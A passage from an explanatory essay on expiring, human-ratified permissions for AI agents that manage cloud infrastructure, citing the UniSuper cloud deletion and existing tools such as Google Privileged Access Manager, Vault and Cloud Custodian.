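Parkinson and colleagues would make repeated requests harder to make and, if the demand continued, ask the owner, here the engineer, to consider changing the agent's baseline permissions. This replaces many small decisions with one larger one, which the engineer may take more seriously. But if the engineer approves that change out of habit too, the agent gets a permission that no longer expires.

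### A lapse that would switch off a needed service

In May 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost its private cloud, a set of servers reserved for it, because of an end date nobody knew about. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff had left one field blank when they set up the servers in early 2023. The system therefore set a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. It sent no warning because it sent them only for deletions that customers requested. Google and UniSuper worked for several days to restore the service, using backups that the deletion hadn't affected.

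The scheme would reject any grant with a blank field, and it would suspend results instead of deleting them. But suspension can also cause an outage. Suppose the agent replaces a broken load balancer, which distributes visitors among the web servers, and the engineer falls ill before ratifying the change. Suspending the new load balancer would take the website down. Load balancers are therefore on the list of essential types, so this one keeps running while the system calls the deputy.

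Essential results stay in place while they await a decision, as French ordinances do under Article 38 once a ratification bill has been filed. To give the company a reason to decide, which the French government lacks, the system starts no new grant while a decision is overdue. The drawback is that the agent can't repair anything else until the engineer or deputy answers.

The list can also be incomplete. Checking which results are in use helps, but it can't replace the list, because a job that prepares the quarterly tax figures may look unused for weeks, and nobody will notice its suspension until the figures are due. It also can't replace consent, because an intruder may be using the port the agent opened.

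Credentials that the agent obtains with its own access expire when its grant does. If the website's database password were one of them, the website would lose access to its database at 9:00 on Tuesday. The company should issue such passwords to the website directly, with an end date that doesn't depend on the agent's grant.

### What current tools support

A company could assemble much of the first half of the scheme from existing products. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a service that gives a person or an agent extra roles for a limited time, removes them when the time is up and logs the events. The agent can choose to request just part of the access it is entitled to, and can give it back early. Administrators can also name agents as approvers, but this company should not use that option. The service may fail if something else edits the permission entries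 it manages, which is another reason not to let the agent edit permissions.

Microsoft offers time-limited access for agents with a default close to the scheme's. A named human sponsor receives a notice before the access expires, and the access ends if the sponsor does nothing. If the sponsor asks for an extension, the company can require a new approval.

Vault, a program that issues and stores credentials, already revokes every credential leased through a token when it revokes the token itself, according to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*. Fixed passwords that someone has merely stored in Vault have no lease, so they aren't revoked with the token.

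Cloud platforms can also write the record. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, logs the calls that agents make through its tool server. It also documents another agent service whose calls to other services appear under the agent's role, separately from users' actions. But a log entry may not show which person the agent was working for. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. They also report that the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

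Cloud Custodian, a program that applies a company's rules to its cloud resources, has a partial counterpart to lapse. It can delete resources that nobody uses, whereas the scheme suspends permissions that nobody has approved. Cloud Custodian's *EBS* describes a rule that marks unattached storage disks for later deletion and removes the mark if someone attaches them again. Its *ELB* describes a similar rule for load balancers, which messages the owner and deletes the load balancer after 14 days without any servers attached.

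Most of the second half of the scheme, from filing onwards, has not been built. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* lists twelve statuses, such as "Active", "Ended" and "Revoked", all of which describe the grant or the request for it rather than what the agent did with it. Research has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to make them expire or to audit whether they were still current when an agent used them.

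The company would therefore need a register that links each lasting result to its grant, its state and both deadlines. It would also need a decision screen that draws on the platform's record, and a way to suspend each type of result. Surapani and colleagues found that the systems they examined base expiry on time, so ending the grant when the task is done needs extra work.

The company could probably lock earlier results using Google's tag-based conditions, by tagging each expired result and excluding tagged resources from new grants. The agent must not have permission to change the tags.

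*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares 21 research papers and open-source systems with five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given, but few of the research systems did. Strict enforcement by software outside the model was common in the research but nearly absent from the products. The company would need both editable, revocable permissions and strict enforcement, and could start with firewall rules and scheduled jobs, which are easy to switch off and on again.
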